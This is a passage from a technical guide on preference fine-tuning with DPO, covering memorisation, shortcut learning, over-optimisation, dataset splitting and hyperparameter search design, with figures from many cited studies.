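IPO aims to shift the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses by a fixed amount relative to the reference model. Chen and colleagues show that this shift may be too small to put the chosen response ahead. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 in log-probability, a target shift of 5 still leaves the rejected response 15 ahead. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not either probability itself, so likelihood displacement can still occur. The experiments by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues involved only three or four possible responses, so they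 are not evidence that IPO produces better language models.

### Memorisation, shortcuts and over-optimisation

Developers use the word "overfitting" for several problems that have different symptoms:

| Problem | Training pairs | Held-out pairs | Newly written responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Accuracy near 100% from the second epoch | Accuracy levels off or falls, loss rises | Large changes on training prompts, little improvement on new ones |
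| Shortcut | High accuracy | High accuracy | Longer, or in the same style whatever the prompt |
| Over-optimisation | Loss keeps falling | Accuracy may keep rising | Quality falls as the model moves far from the reference |

A model memorises when it learns the training pairs one by one instead of learning what they have in common. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, give an example from supervised training. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to recognise paraphrased questions. With 2,830 examples and 40 epochs, the training loss fell to 0.033, but the held-out loss was 0.770 and held-out accuracy was 78.7%. With 283,000 examples and 8 epochs, the training loss was 0.200, the held-out loss was 0.280, and held-out accuracy was 88.7%.

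Memorisation can show up in training logs only from the second epoch. During the first, the software computes the accuracy on each batch before the model has trained on it, so the logged figure is a held-out accuracy. The logged accuracy often jumps at the start of the second epoch, when training returns to the same pairs.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels but isn't what the developer wants the model to learn, such as length, formatting or a polite opening. Held-out pairs from the same source contain the same shortcut, so a model that relies on it still gets good loss and accuracy on them. The simplest test for a length shortcut is to measure how often the chosen response is the longer one, and to compute accuracy separately for the pairs where it is and the pairs where it isn't. Suppose the chosen response is longer in two thirds of held-out pairs. A model with 90% accuracy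 on those pairs and 30% on the rest has an overall accuracy of 70%, but it has mostly learned to prefer longer responses.

Shortcuts are especially likely if every chosen response comes from one model and every rejected response from another, because the trained model can learn to tell the two models' writing apart. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies this kind of dataset, with the larger model's response always labelled as chosen. It uses a length-normalised DPO loss to reduce length bias. In the earlier example of a 400-token and a 250-token response, dividing each response's change by its length reduces the margin from 3 to zero. This correction does not address shortcuts in tone or formatting.

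Unlike memorisation, over-optimisation can occur while accuracy on held-out pairs is still improving. It can also happen with a large dataset. A developer can detect it only by having the model write responses and scoring them.

Memorisation does not always make a model behave worse. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts. After one epoch of DPO, the model had perfect accuracy on the training pairs, and they described it as strongly overfitted. Yet their best model, trained with DPO for three epochs, scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench and had a 90.6% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 7.00 and 86.1% after one epoch. However, longer DPO training lowered the scores if the preceding SFT stage had lasted more than one epoch.

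Later experiments by Pipano and colleagues and by Barla and colleagues showed that extra epochs eventually stop helping. Barla and colleagues used the same preference dataset as Zephyr, and their starting points included a public version of Zephyr's SFT model, so Zephyr's three epochs may have ended before performance began to decline. Perfect training accuracy is therefore a reason to start checking the model's own responses at every checkpoint rather than to stop the run.

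### Dataset size and over-optimisation

The first systematic measurements of the effect of data size come from reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and held out 10% for validation. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

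More data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a validation loss only slightly better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one did not change the gold score, but training for one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of model size and data size, which gives some support for using validation loss. But the same gold model provided both the validation labels and the final scores, so the labels had none of the errors and biases of a real dataset.

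Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a formula for the effect of data. In a simplified model, where response rewards follow a normal distribution, the largest possible improvement in true reward grows approximately as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the reference model. If K is much smaller than ln M, the model has not made full use of the data. If K is much larger, the model is optimising against errors in the proxy. The KL divergence that a dataset can support therefore grows very slowly. Leaving constants aside, ln M is 6.9 for 1,000 pairs and 11.5 for 100,000.

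Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled up to 8,192 responses and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. With the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

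If the improvement were exactly proportional to the square root of ln M, going from 1,000 to 10,000 pairs would increase it by about 15%. That should encourage developers with small datasets, but Aouad and colleagues' results mix the effect of more pairs with the effect of more varied prompts. They had 300 comparisons for every prompt, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. They also selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a language model, so the formula may not describe DPO.

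Direct experiments on DPO also show that a large dataset can be cut considerably without much loss of performance. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all the pairs in each of four datasets, on a random 10%, and on the 10% whose two responses differed least in implicit reward, computed with another DPO model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model's was 2.6%.

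| Dataset | Pairs | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

On average, the random subsets did almost as well as the full datasets, at 18.1% against 18.3%. Using a random tenth of the pairs hurt reward models more, lowering their average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 74.4% to 71.2%. The smallest subset still had about 6,100 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a few hundred.

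At that scale, the number of distinct prompts may matter more than the number of pairs. Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original lines as the chosen response and the model's own continuation as the rejected one. They first made 65 pairs from 65 sonnets. Expanding the set to 325 pairs by adding more rejected continuations for the same sonnets did not improve the results.

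A small dataset also contains fewer good responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO has no mechanism for raising the probability of a high-quality response that is missing from the pairs, however low the loss gets. In practice a model can generalise from similar responses, but this helps little if the chosen responses in the dataset are mediocre.

### Splitting a small dataset

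Developers should split the data by prompt, so that pairs with the same prompt are either all in the training set or all held out. In Feng and Yang's set of 325 pairs, each sonnet appears five times with the same chosen response. If a developer held out a random 20% of the pairs, about 99.8% of the held-out pairs would share a sonnet with at least one training pair. A model that had memorised the sonnets would then appear to have generalised. For the same reason, held-out prompts should not appear in the SFT data.

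If the pairs come from a few sources, such as conversations, documents, templates or annotators, holding out whole sources is safer. This makes the test harder and closer to real use, because new users will not follow the templates in the training data. It also makes the result depend on which source the developer holds out, so it works best with at least five or six sources.

Developers should deal with near-duplicates before splitting the data. They can find them by measuring how many word sequences two prompts share or by comparing the prompts' embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. They can then keep one pair from each group of near-duplicates, or keep the whole group on one side of the split. Aouad and colleagues removed repeated pairs and pairs with identical responses.

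Duplicates can also distort training. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a toy problem with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the best response the highest probability, 48%. When the comparison between the two weaker responses appeared 50 times and the others five times each, the best response became the least likely, at 21%. The toy model was too restricted to fit all the comparisons, so it fitted the most frequent one. A large language model is far more flexible, but a short run with a low learning rate also favours whatever appears most often.

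With only a few hundred pairs, any single split leaves too little data for either training or validation. Cross-validation reduces this problem. In five-fold cross-validation with 500 pairs, the developer divides the prompts into five groups, trains each configuration five times with a different group held out, and averages the results. Each run trains on about 400 pairs, and each pair is used for validation once per configuration. The developer then retrains the best configuration on all 500 pairs. This takes five times as many runs as a single split, but a run on 400 pairs is short. The developer can use fewer runs by repeating a random split by prompt two or three times and checking whether the same configuration performs best each time.

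The winning configuration's cross-validation score still overestimates its performance, because the developer chose the configuration for its high score. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), a study of general hyperparameter search, addresses this by using half of the folds to select configurations and the other half to report results. The results on the two halves differed somewhat. With preference data, the developer can set aside some prompts before creating the folds and use them only for the final test.

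The uncertainty of a held-out accuracy depends mainly on the number of pairs. If p is the measured proportion and n the number of independent pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 70%, this gives:

| Held-out pairs | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 57% to 83% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 61% to 79% |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 64% to 76% |
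| 500 | 2.0 points | 66% to 74% |
| 1,300 | 1.3 points | 68% to 72% |

Halving the sampling error in measured accuracy takes four times as many held-out pairs. With 50 pairs, a developer can tell a model that has learned something from one that performs at chance, but cannot rank configurations whose accuracies differ by a few percentage points. Mahadik and colleagues' 1,300 pairs are enough for much finer comparisons, although a precisely measured accuracy can still be a poor predictor of behaviour.

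The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. A model tends to get pairs that share a prompt right or wrong together, which makes the true standard error larger than the formula gives. If 250 held-out pairs come from 50 prompts with five pairs each, and results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as about 83 independent pairs. The standard error is then 5.0 points instead of 2.9.

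Scoring the model's own responses avoids part of this problem because it requires only prompts, which usually take much less work to produce than labelled pairs. A developer with 300 pairs could train on most of them, keep 50 to check for memorisation, and write several hundred new prompts to measure the target behaviour.

### Remedies

With a small dataset, the most direct remedy is to check the labels by hand. At one minute per pair, 500 pairs take a little over eight hours. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels in five open datasets with the scores of an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, the two agreed on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes, but a person can judge them case by case. The paper also describes a mixture of the five datasets that leaves out noisy and redundant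 pairs. This mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks.

Automatic filters can treat the same pair in opposite ways. Djuhera and colleagues removed pairs in which the rewards contradicted the label. Qi and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest reward gaps and ranked negative gaps as the smallest, so they first selected pairs whose labels contradicted their scoring model's rewards. Both groups reported improvements. In a small dataset, a flagged pair is worth reading before the developer deletes it or gives it more weight.

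Fewer epochs, a lower learning rate and a higher β all limit how far the model moves from the reference, so they partly substitute for one another. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping, though they warn that this may depend on other hyperparameters. A developer with little data could therefore fix β at a standard value, search over the learning rate, and save frequent checkpoints.

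Advice about epochs from large datasets does not apply directly to small ones. With a batch size of 32, one epoch of Zephyr's data was about 2,000 updates, whereas one epoch of 500 pairs is 16. A small dataset may need several epochs before the model changes at all. Tracking the number of updates and the KL divergence is more useful than following a rule such as "train for one epoch".

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) limit how much of the model can change. In Feng and Yang's paraphrase experiment, LoRA had a smaller gap between training and held-out results than full fine-tuning, but its held-out accuracy after three epochs was lower (86.3% against 89.2%). Adding a DPO stage raised the best accuracy from 87.7% to 88.5% with LoRA and from 89.9% to 90.1% with full fine-tuning. These are single runs with a very small model and a large dataset. A smaller gap doesn't help if the held-out result is worse,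 so the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning should depend on their held-out behaviour.

Label smoothing changes the loss to allow for wrong labels. It treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(\beta m) - \varepsilon\ln\sigma(-\beta m)$$

With label smoothing, the loss has a minimum at a margin of (1/β) ln((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1, this is about 22 when β = 0.1 and 4.4 when β = 0.5. Like IPO, label smoothing gives the margin a finite target and restores β's influence on the end point. But it assumes the same error rate ε for every pair, including those where the better response is obvious. It also has no effect on shortcut learning, since the labels that favour a shortcut are mostly consistent.

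Adding an SFT loss protects against displacement, but its effect on general performance varies. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) reports that adding it to DPO changed Llama-3-8B's average benchmark score from 59.7 to 59.5 when training began from the base model, and from 62.1 to 64.2 when it began from the instruction-tuned model. Barla and colleagues explain that the term can in theory protect against over-optimisation, but the guarantee requires a model whose distribution is close to that of the preference data. Developers often lack such a model, for example when proprietary models wrote the responses. With a few hundred pairs and many epochs, the SFT term can also make the model memorise the chosen responses word for word.

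Ensembles work because models trained on different data tend to make different mistakes. In PEPO, the members are separate LoRA adapters, and each response gets the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, apart from a correction for each prompt. Suppose three members give response A probabilities of 60%, 50% and 5%, and response B probabilities of 30%, 30% and 35%. The minimums are 5% and 30%, so the combined model produces B six times as often as A, although two of the three members give A the higher probability.

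PEPO suits small datasets less well than its purpose suggests. If five members split a dataset of 500 pairs, each gets only 100, and if all the pairs contain the same shortcut, all the members will learn it. Generating text also takes more computation. In the exact version, one member proposes a response and the algorithm accepts or rejects it based on how much the others agree, so prompts that divide the members need many attempts. Barla and colleagues found that the number of members matters much more than PEPO's other new hyperparameter, so a developer has one more setting to choose using very little validation data.

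## Designing the search over hyperparameters

A hyperparameter search trains a model with each of several configurations, scores the models and keeps the best one. The search cannot select a configuration it never tried, so the developer has to choose carefully which hyperparameters to vary and over what ranges.

### Which hyperparameters to vary

A developer should use most of the runs to vary the learning rate and β together, because the best value of one usually depends on the other. β determines how large the margin on a pair must become before training stops increasing it, and the learning rate determines how quickly the margin grows. Mahadik and colleagues varied the two together, using a shared grid of three learning rates and three values of β.

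The number of epochs is the next hyperparameter to consider searching over. Each value needs its own run if the learning rate falls to zero over training, as it usually does. With a linear schedule, the learning rate is still at about two thirds of its peak after the first epoch of a three-epoch run, so the checkpoint saved then is not the model a one-epoch run would have produced. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tried one, two and three epochs in early DPO experiments, settled on two, and then searched over the other settings.

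Some variants of DPO have extra hyperparameters. SimPO has a target margin γ, the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a setting α that adjusts this target for each pair, depending on how far the model has already moved from the reference on that pair. Three values each for the learning rate, β, γ and α make 81 configurations, compared with nine for the learning rate and β alone. Tying two hyperparameters together reduces the number of runs. Gorbatovski and colleagues, for example, kept γ at half of β in their 8-billion-parameter SimPO experiments.

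Most other settings can stay fixed, including the batch size and the shape of the learning-rate schedule. The SFT stage also has hyperparameters, which affect the model that DPO starts from. Mahadik and colleagues tested five SFT learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. Only the highest was consistently poor, so they used 3 × 10⁻⁵ for every model. They did not search the SFT and DPO settings jointly.

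### Spacing and ranges

Learning rates and values of β should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before. Doubling a learning rate tends to have a similar effect whether it starts at 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶, whereas adding 10⁻⁷ doubles the first rate and raises the second by only 10%.

Sampling a hyperparameter uniformly on a linear scale puts most of the runs at the top of the range. In their early search for the lowest validation loss, Mahadik and colleagues sampled β uniformly between 0.05 and 1 for the smallest model. Only about 5% of draws from that range fall below 0.1, compared with 23% on a logarithmic scale. The run with the lowest loss had a β of 0.053, near the bottom of the range.

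Published search ranges differ widely. The table includes the DPO search from *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which trained a DPO model and then used it as the reference model for a second run from the original starting point.

| Search | Model size (parameters) | Learning rates | β | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahadik and colleagues, shared grid | 0.6 to 14 billion | 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 | 9 |
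| Pan and colleagues | 3 and 7 billion | Five, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Seven, from 0.005 to 1 | 15 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama models | 3 and 8 billion | 5, 7 and 10 × 10⁻⁷ | Six, from 0.001 to 0.1 | 18 |
| Wang and colleagues | 70 billion | 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001, 0.01 | 6 |

The learning-rate ranges in these studies hardly overlap. Pan and colleagues and Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the same highest rate, which is the lowest in Mahadik and colleagues' shared grid. Wang and colleagues tested only rates below it. The best rates ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the 70-billion-parameter model to 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the smallest Qwen models, a factor of 40.

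A developer who knows little about a new model could start with a coarse grid, for example learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ with β values of 0.01 and 0.1. These eight runs show roughly where good configurations lie, and the developer can then search that region with a finer grid. It helps to fix the total number of runs in advance and reserve about a third of them for the finer grid. Without a fixed total, the developer may be tempted to keep adding runs until one happens to score well.

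### Winners on the edge of the grid

If the winning configuration has the highest or lowest tested value of a hyperparameter, a better value may lie outside the range. The developer should test another value or two in that direction and stop when the scores start to fall.

For their 14-billion-parameter model, Mahadik and colleagues extended the shared learning-rate grid from a minimum of 10⁻⁶ down to 8 × 10⁻⁸. The best rate for chat was 4 × 10⁻⁷, below the old minimum but above the new one. The same rate was best at 8 billion parameters, but it was the lowest they tested there.

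The lowest β in the main experiment, 0.01, gave the best average score across all eleven benchmarks at every model size. This suggested testing lower values, but the extra value added at 4 billion parameters, 0.08, was at the high end of the range.

In other work too, the best configuration is often at the edge of the range tested. Nine of the 16 best configurations that Pan and colleagues report have the highest learning rate they tested. Gorbatovski and colleagues left out their lowest rate, 3 × 10⁻⁷, for DPO and IPO on the Llama models because results had steadily worsened as the rate fell from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. This avoided runs that would probably have done badly, but the same trend was a reason to try rates above 10⁻⁶. With the same preference dataset and a Qwen model of similar size, Mahadik and colleagues got their best overall result at 4 × 10⁻⁶.

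### Searching in stages

Pan and colleagues reduced the number of runs by searching in two stages. They first fixed the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and tried seven values of β. They then tried four other learning rates with each of the two best values of β. This took 15 runs, whereas a full grid of the same values would have taken 35.

A search in stages can miss the best configuration when the learning rate and β interact. A high learning rate moves the model quickly, and a large β stops it from going too far, so the two may work well together even if each does badly with a moderate value of the other. The invented win rates below show this pattern.

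| Learning rate | β = 0.01 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 55% | 52% | 49% |
| 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 53% | 56% | 52% |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 46% | 54% | 59% |

With the learning rate fixed at 6 × 10⁻⁷, the best β is 0.03. Varying the learning rate at that β gives no improvement, so the search ends at 56%. It misses the best configuration, which reaches 59% with β = 0.1. Carrying the two best values of β forward would miss it too, because 0.1 came last in the first stage.

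In Pan and colleagues' results, 13 of the 16 best configurations have a learning rate other than 6 × 10⁻⁷, so for those 13 they had chosen β at one learning rate and used it at another. A third stage that tests β again at the new learning rate would catch some of these cases. A coarse grid over both hyperparameters is safer, and with three values of each it takes only two more runs than the two-stage search in the table above.

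### Comparing methods with unequal tuning

Researchers often search over hyperparameters to compare training methods, and the comparison is fair only if they have a similar chance of finding good settings for each method. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the win rates of their configurations are normally distributed with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of six random configurations will average about 53.8%, and the best of 75 about 57.2%, so the method with more runs would seem 3.4 points better.

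Wang and colleagues tried more configurations for PPO than for DPO because they found PPO more sensitive to its hyperparameters. They also ran a small search for REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Learning rates | KL penalties | Batch sizes | Configurations | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 52.8% |
| PPO | 5 | 5 | 3 | 75 | 58.6% |
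| REINFORCE | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 85.0% |

PPO's 5.8-point lead over DPO may be partly due to its larger hyperparameter search, but REINFORCE's much larger lead over PPO cannot be, because REINFORCE's search covered about a ninth as many configurations as PPO's. The PPO and DPO searches differed even more in compute than in number of configurations, because a PPO model took 50 node-hours to train and a DPO model took 16. If every run was completed, the PPO search used about 39 times as much compute as the DPO search.

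A method can also look poor because researchers left one of its hyperparameters at a default value. ORPO and ASFT, two losses that use no reference model, originally had no β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it. This raised ORPO's win rate on summarising forum posts by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. ASFT ended at 87.2%, about 4 points behind DPO rather than about 47.

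The same values of β do not suit every loss, because β has a different role in each. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried values from 0.00005 to 0.003 for one loss and from 0.05 to 5 for another, usually with four learning rates for each β. The searches still differed in size. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they tried seven configurations for SimPO, all with the same learning rate, 18 for DPO, and 36 for NCA, a loss that scores each response separately.

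In this case the imbalance strengthens their main conclusion, that losses based on the difference between the two responses, such as DPO and SimPO, did better than losses that score each response separately. The main search had 67 configurations for the first group and 112 for the second, so the group that did worse was tuned more. SimPO reached 21.5% on Arena-Hard with seven configurations, and NCA reached 15.1% with 36. Averaging each loss's three best configurations on AlpacaEval gave the same division between the groups, so the result did not depend on a single lucky run. The order within the first group is much less certain, because the scores were close and the searches differed in size.

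A new method has an advantage in a hyperparameter search if it includes an older one as a special case. AlphaDPO with α = 0 is SimPO. If a search over α includes 0 and covers the same values of the other hyperparameters, AlphaDPO's best score on the selection prompts can only match or exceed SimPO's, even if α doesn't help. The comparison therefore needs new prompts and an equal number of runs for both methods. Pan and colleagues' method similarly involves two searches, one for the first DPO model and one for the second. They compared it with two-epoch DPO to match the training compute, but this doesn't equalize the number of configurations tried.

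Tuning methods equally takes a lot of compute. Gorbatovski and colleagues needed three to six hours on eight GPUs to run one configuration, and about 651 GPU-days for all their experiments.

### Settings from another model or dataset

Mahadik and colleagues' results suggest that it is risky to avoid most of the search by reusing settings that worked elsewhere, for example by tuning a small model and applying the result to a large one.

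The nine shared configurations ranked differently on the chat benchmarks for small and large models. The rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters correlated at 0.70, and those at 4, 8 and 14 billion correlated with one another at 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so configurations that were good for the small models tended to be bad for the large ones. The two judge models disagreed about the smallest model but agreed closely at 1.7 billion parameters, so unreliable judging is unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

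The same configuration, with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.01, had the best average score across all eleven benchmarks at both small sizes. At 4 billion parameters its regret was 0.997, almost the worst of the nine configurations, but at 8 billion it was only 0.29. The best configuration at 4 billion had a regret of 0.22 at 8 billion and 0.78 at 14 billion. A small difference in model size therefore does not guarantee that settings will transfer.

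Settings did not transfer reliably between model families either. The rankings for the smallest Qwen and Llama models had a correlation of 0.67, but the correlation was −0.67 for models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and −0.40 for models of 8 billion. With nine configurations, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction can easily arise by chance, so these figures show that agreement is unreliable but not how often rankings reverse.

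Changing the preference dataset mattered just as much. Mahadik and colleagues first trained the nine configurations on Dolci, an open collection made for the Olmo 3 models. They then repeated the training on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models, and evaluated the results on the same benchmarks. The table gives each winner's learning rate, followed by its β.

| Model size (parameters) | Winner on Dolci | Winner on UltraFeedback | Regret of Dolci winner on UltraFeedback | Regret of UltraFeedback winner on Dolci |
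|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the two largest sizes, the best of the nine configurations for each dataset was the worst for the other. The best configurations for UltraFeedback all had the highest learning rate in the grid, so the true difference between the datasets could be larger.

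The length of the runs may explain part of this. One epoch is about 2,031 updates for Dolci and 469 for UltraFeedback, and a run with fewer updates needs a higher learning rate to change the model as much. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best learning rate times the number of updates is about 0.002 for both datasets. Mahadik and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not account for the change in β. Still, a developer who moves to a much smaller dataset has good reason to include higher learning rates in the search.

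Settings from a similar project are still useful. Mahadik and colleagues recommend centring a new grid on them, then running a small search on the actual model and data.

### Partial runs

A developer can reduce the compute that search needs by training every configuration for a short time and finishing only the best ones. This works if the early ranking resembles the final one. Mahadik and colleagues checked this by scoring each configuration on all eleven benchmarks after 600 updates, about 30% of a run, and again at the end.

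| Model size (parameters) | Rank correlation between 30% and the end |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.85 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 |
| 8 billion | 0.76 |
| 14 billion | 0.63 |

With UltraFeedback, chat benchmark scores at about 30% of the run had correlations between 0.65 and 0.85 with the final scores. At 4 billion parameters, the configuration that led after 600 updates was also the best at the end. Across all configurations of one model size, the correlation between final validation loss and the same benchmarks was never above 0.37. Loss did about as well as the early scores only at 14 billion parameters, and only in comparisons between runs with the same β.

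Earlier comparisons are less dependable. At 1.7 billion parameters, the chat ranking after about 20% of the UltraFeedback run had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, but this rose to 0.72 by about 30%. Comparisons at 20% worked better for the Llama models, where the early leader was the eventual winner at 3 and 8 billion parameters and had a regret of about 0.15 at 1 billion. Because the reliability of early rankings varies so much, continuing several configurations is safer than picking one.

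Early comparisons may favour high learning rates, because models trained at high rates have moved further from the reference model and may already show most of their improvement. One precaution is to keep training at least one promising configuration with a lower rate.

The developer should set up the learning-rate schedule for the full run, pause after 30% of the updates, and save the optimiser's state along with the weights so that the chosen runs can continue. Mahadik and colleagues took their early scores from checkpoints of full-length runs, in which the learning rate was still at about 78% of its peak at that point. A separate short run in which the rate falls to zero by update 600 would produce a different model, and the correlations above may not apply to it.

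### A worked budget

Mahadik and colleagues' records for the 8-billion-parameter model provide realistic compute figures. Training 15 configurations took 1,578 GPU-hours, about 105 per run. Evaluating 11 checkpoints per run took 500 GPU-hours, about 3 per checkpoint. The table uses these figures to compare nine full runs with a search that trains nine configurations for 30% of a full run and continues three of them to the end.

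| | Nine full runs | Nine to 30%, three continued |
|---|---|---|
| Training, in full-run equivalents | 9 | 2.7 + 2.1 = 4.8 |
| Training, in GPU-hours | 947 | 505 |
| Models evaluated | 9 | 12 |
| Evaluation, in GPU-hours | 27 | 36 |
| Total GPU-hours | 974 | 541 |

The search with partial runs uses 44% fewer GPU-hours. Alternatively, the developer could use the full 974 GPU-hours to train 21 configurations for 30% of a full run and continue the best three. That would be enough to cover a much wider range or to extend the grid if the best configuration lies on its edge.

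The compute saved by using partial runs depends on how much evaluation requires. If a full run takes T GPU-hours and evaluating one model takes E, nine full runs with evaluation take 9T + 9E and the search with partial runs takes 4.8T + 12E. The search with partial runs uses less compute only if E is less than 1.4T. With a few hundred preference pairs, a full run might take half a GPU-hour while evaluation still takes three, so nine full runs would take 31.5 GPU-hours and the search with partial runs 38.4. The developer should then finish every run, or use a smaller evaluation at the 30% mark, since the aim there is only to drop clearly poor configurations.

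### Search algorithms

A developer can let an algorithm choose the configurations instead of laying out a grid by hand. The simplest method, random search, draws each configuration independently from the allowed ranges, usually on a logarithmic scale. Nine random draws test nine different learning rates, while a three-by-three grid tests only three, so random search has an advantage if the learning rate matters much more than β. But random draws can leave gaps within the ranges.

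Some algorithms use the results of finished runs to decide what to try next. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) splits these runs into a better and a worse group. It estimates how dense each group is across the search range, then proposes a configuration where the better group is dense relative to the worse one. Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) fits a model that predicts a range of likely scores for each untested configuration. It adjusts the width of these ranges to match the model's errors so far, then uses them to choose a configuration that looks promising or whose score is still very uncertain.

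Other algorithms save compute by stopping weak runs early. Successive halving trains many configurations briefly, keeps the better half, trains those for longer, and repeats. The asynchronous version (ASHA) makes these decisions as results arrive, so no GPU waits for the slowest run. Mahadik and colleagues' version compares runs after 400, 800 and 1,600 updates. If it starts eight configurations and keeps exactly half each time, the eight together use about as much training as 3.4 full runs. BOHB combines this kind of early stopping with a model that proposes new configurations from earlier results.

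Mahadik and colleagues compared the five algorithms in simulation. For each model size, they fitted four statistical models, called surrogates, to their existing results. A surrogate predicts the score of any configuration at any point in training, so the algorithms could search without new training. One surrogate was a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth surface through the measured scores. The other three predicted a score from the one, three or five nearest measured configurations. They ran each algorithm with 25 random seeds, giving it a budget of about 16 full training runs to find the best average chat score.

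The table shows how much better the final configuration was than the one random search chose, averaged over the five model sizes. Gains are in units of the standardised score, where an average configuration scores 0. An asterisk marks a gain that is clearly distinguishable from zero.

| Surrogate | TPE | CQR | ASHA | BOHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.08* | 0.10* |
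| One neighbour | 0.04 | 0.09* | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Three neighbours | 0.06* | 0.11* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Five neighbours | 0.09* | 0.16* | 0.02 | 0.06* |

Only CQR clearly beat random search with every surrogate. The gains were small. With the Gaussian process, random search's choice scored 1.07 on average, and the best algorithm added less than a tenth to that. The gains also varied by model size. With the same surrogate, ASHA gained 0.29 at 14 billion parameters and nothing at 8 billion, while no algorithm gained more than 0.02 at 1.7 billion.

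The simulation somewhat favors ASHA and BOHB because the budget covers training but not evaluation, and both algorithms need extra evaluations during the runs. The surrogates are based on only 10 to 18 real configurations per model size, so the scores between those points are estimates. Mahadik and colleagues did not compare the algorithms with an ordinary grid, so it is unclear whether any of them would beat a well-placed one.

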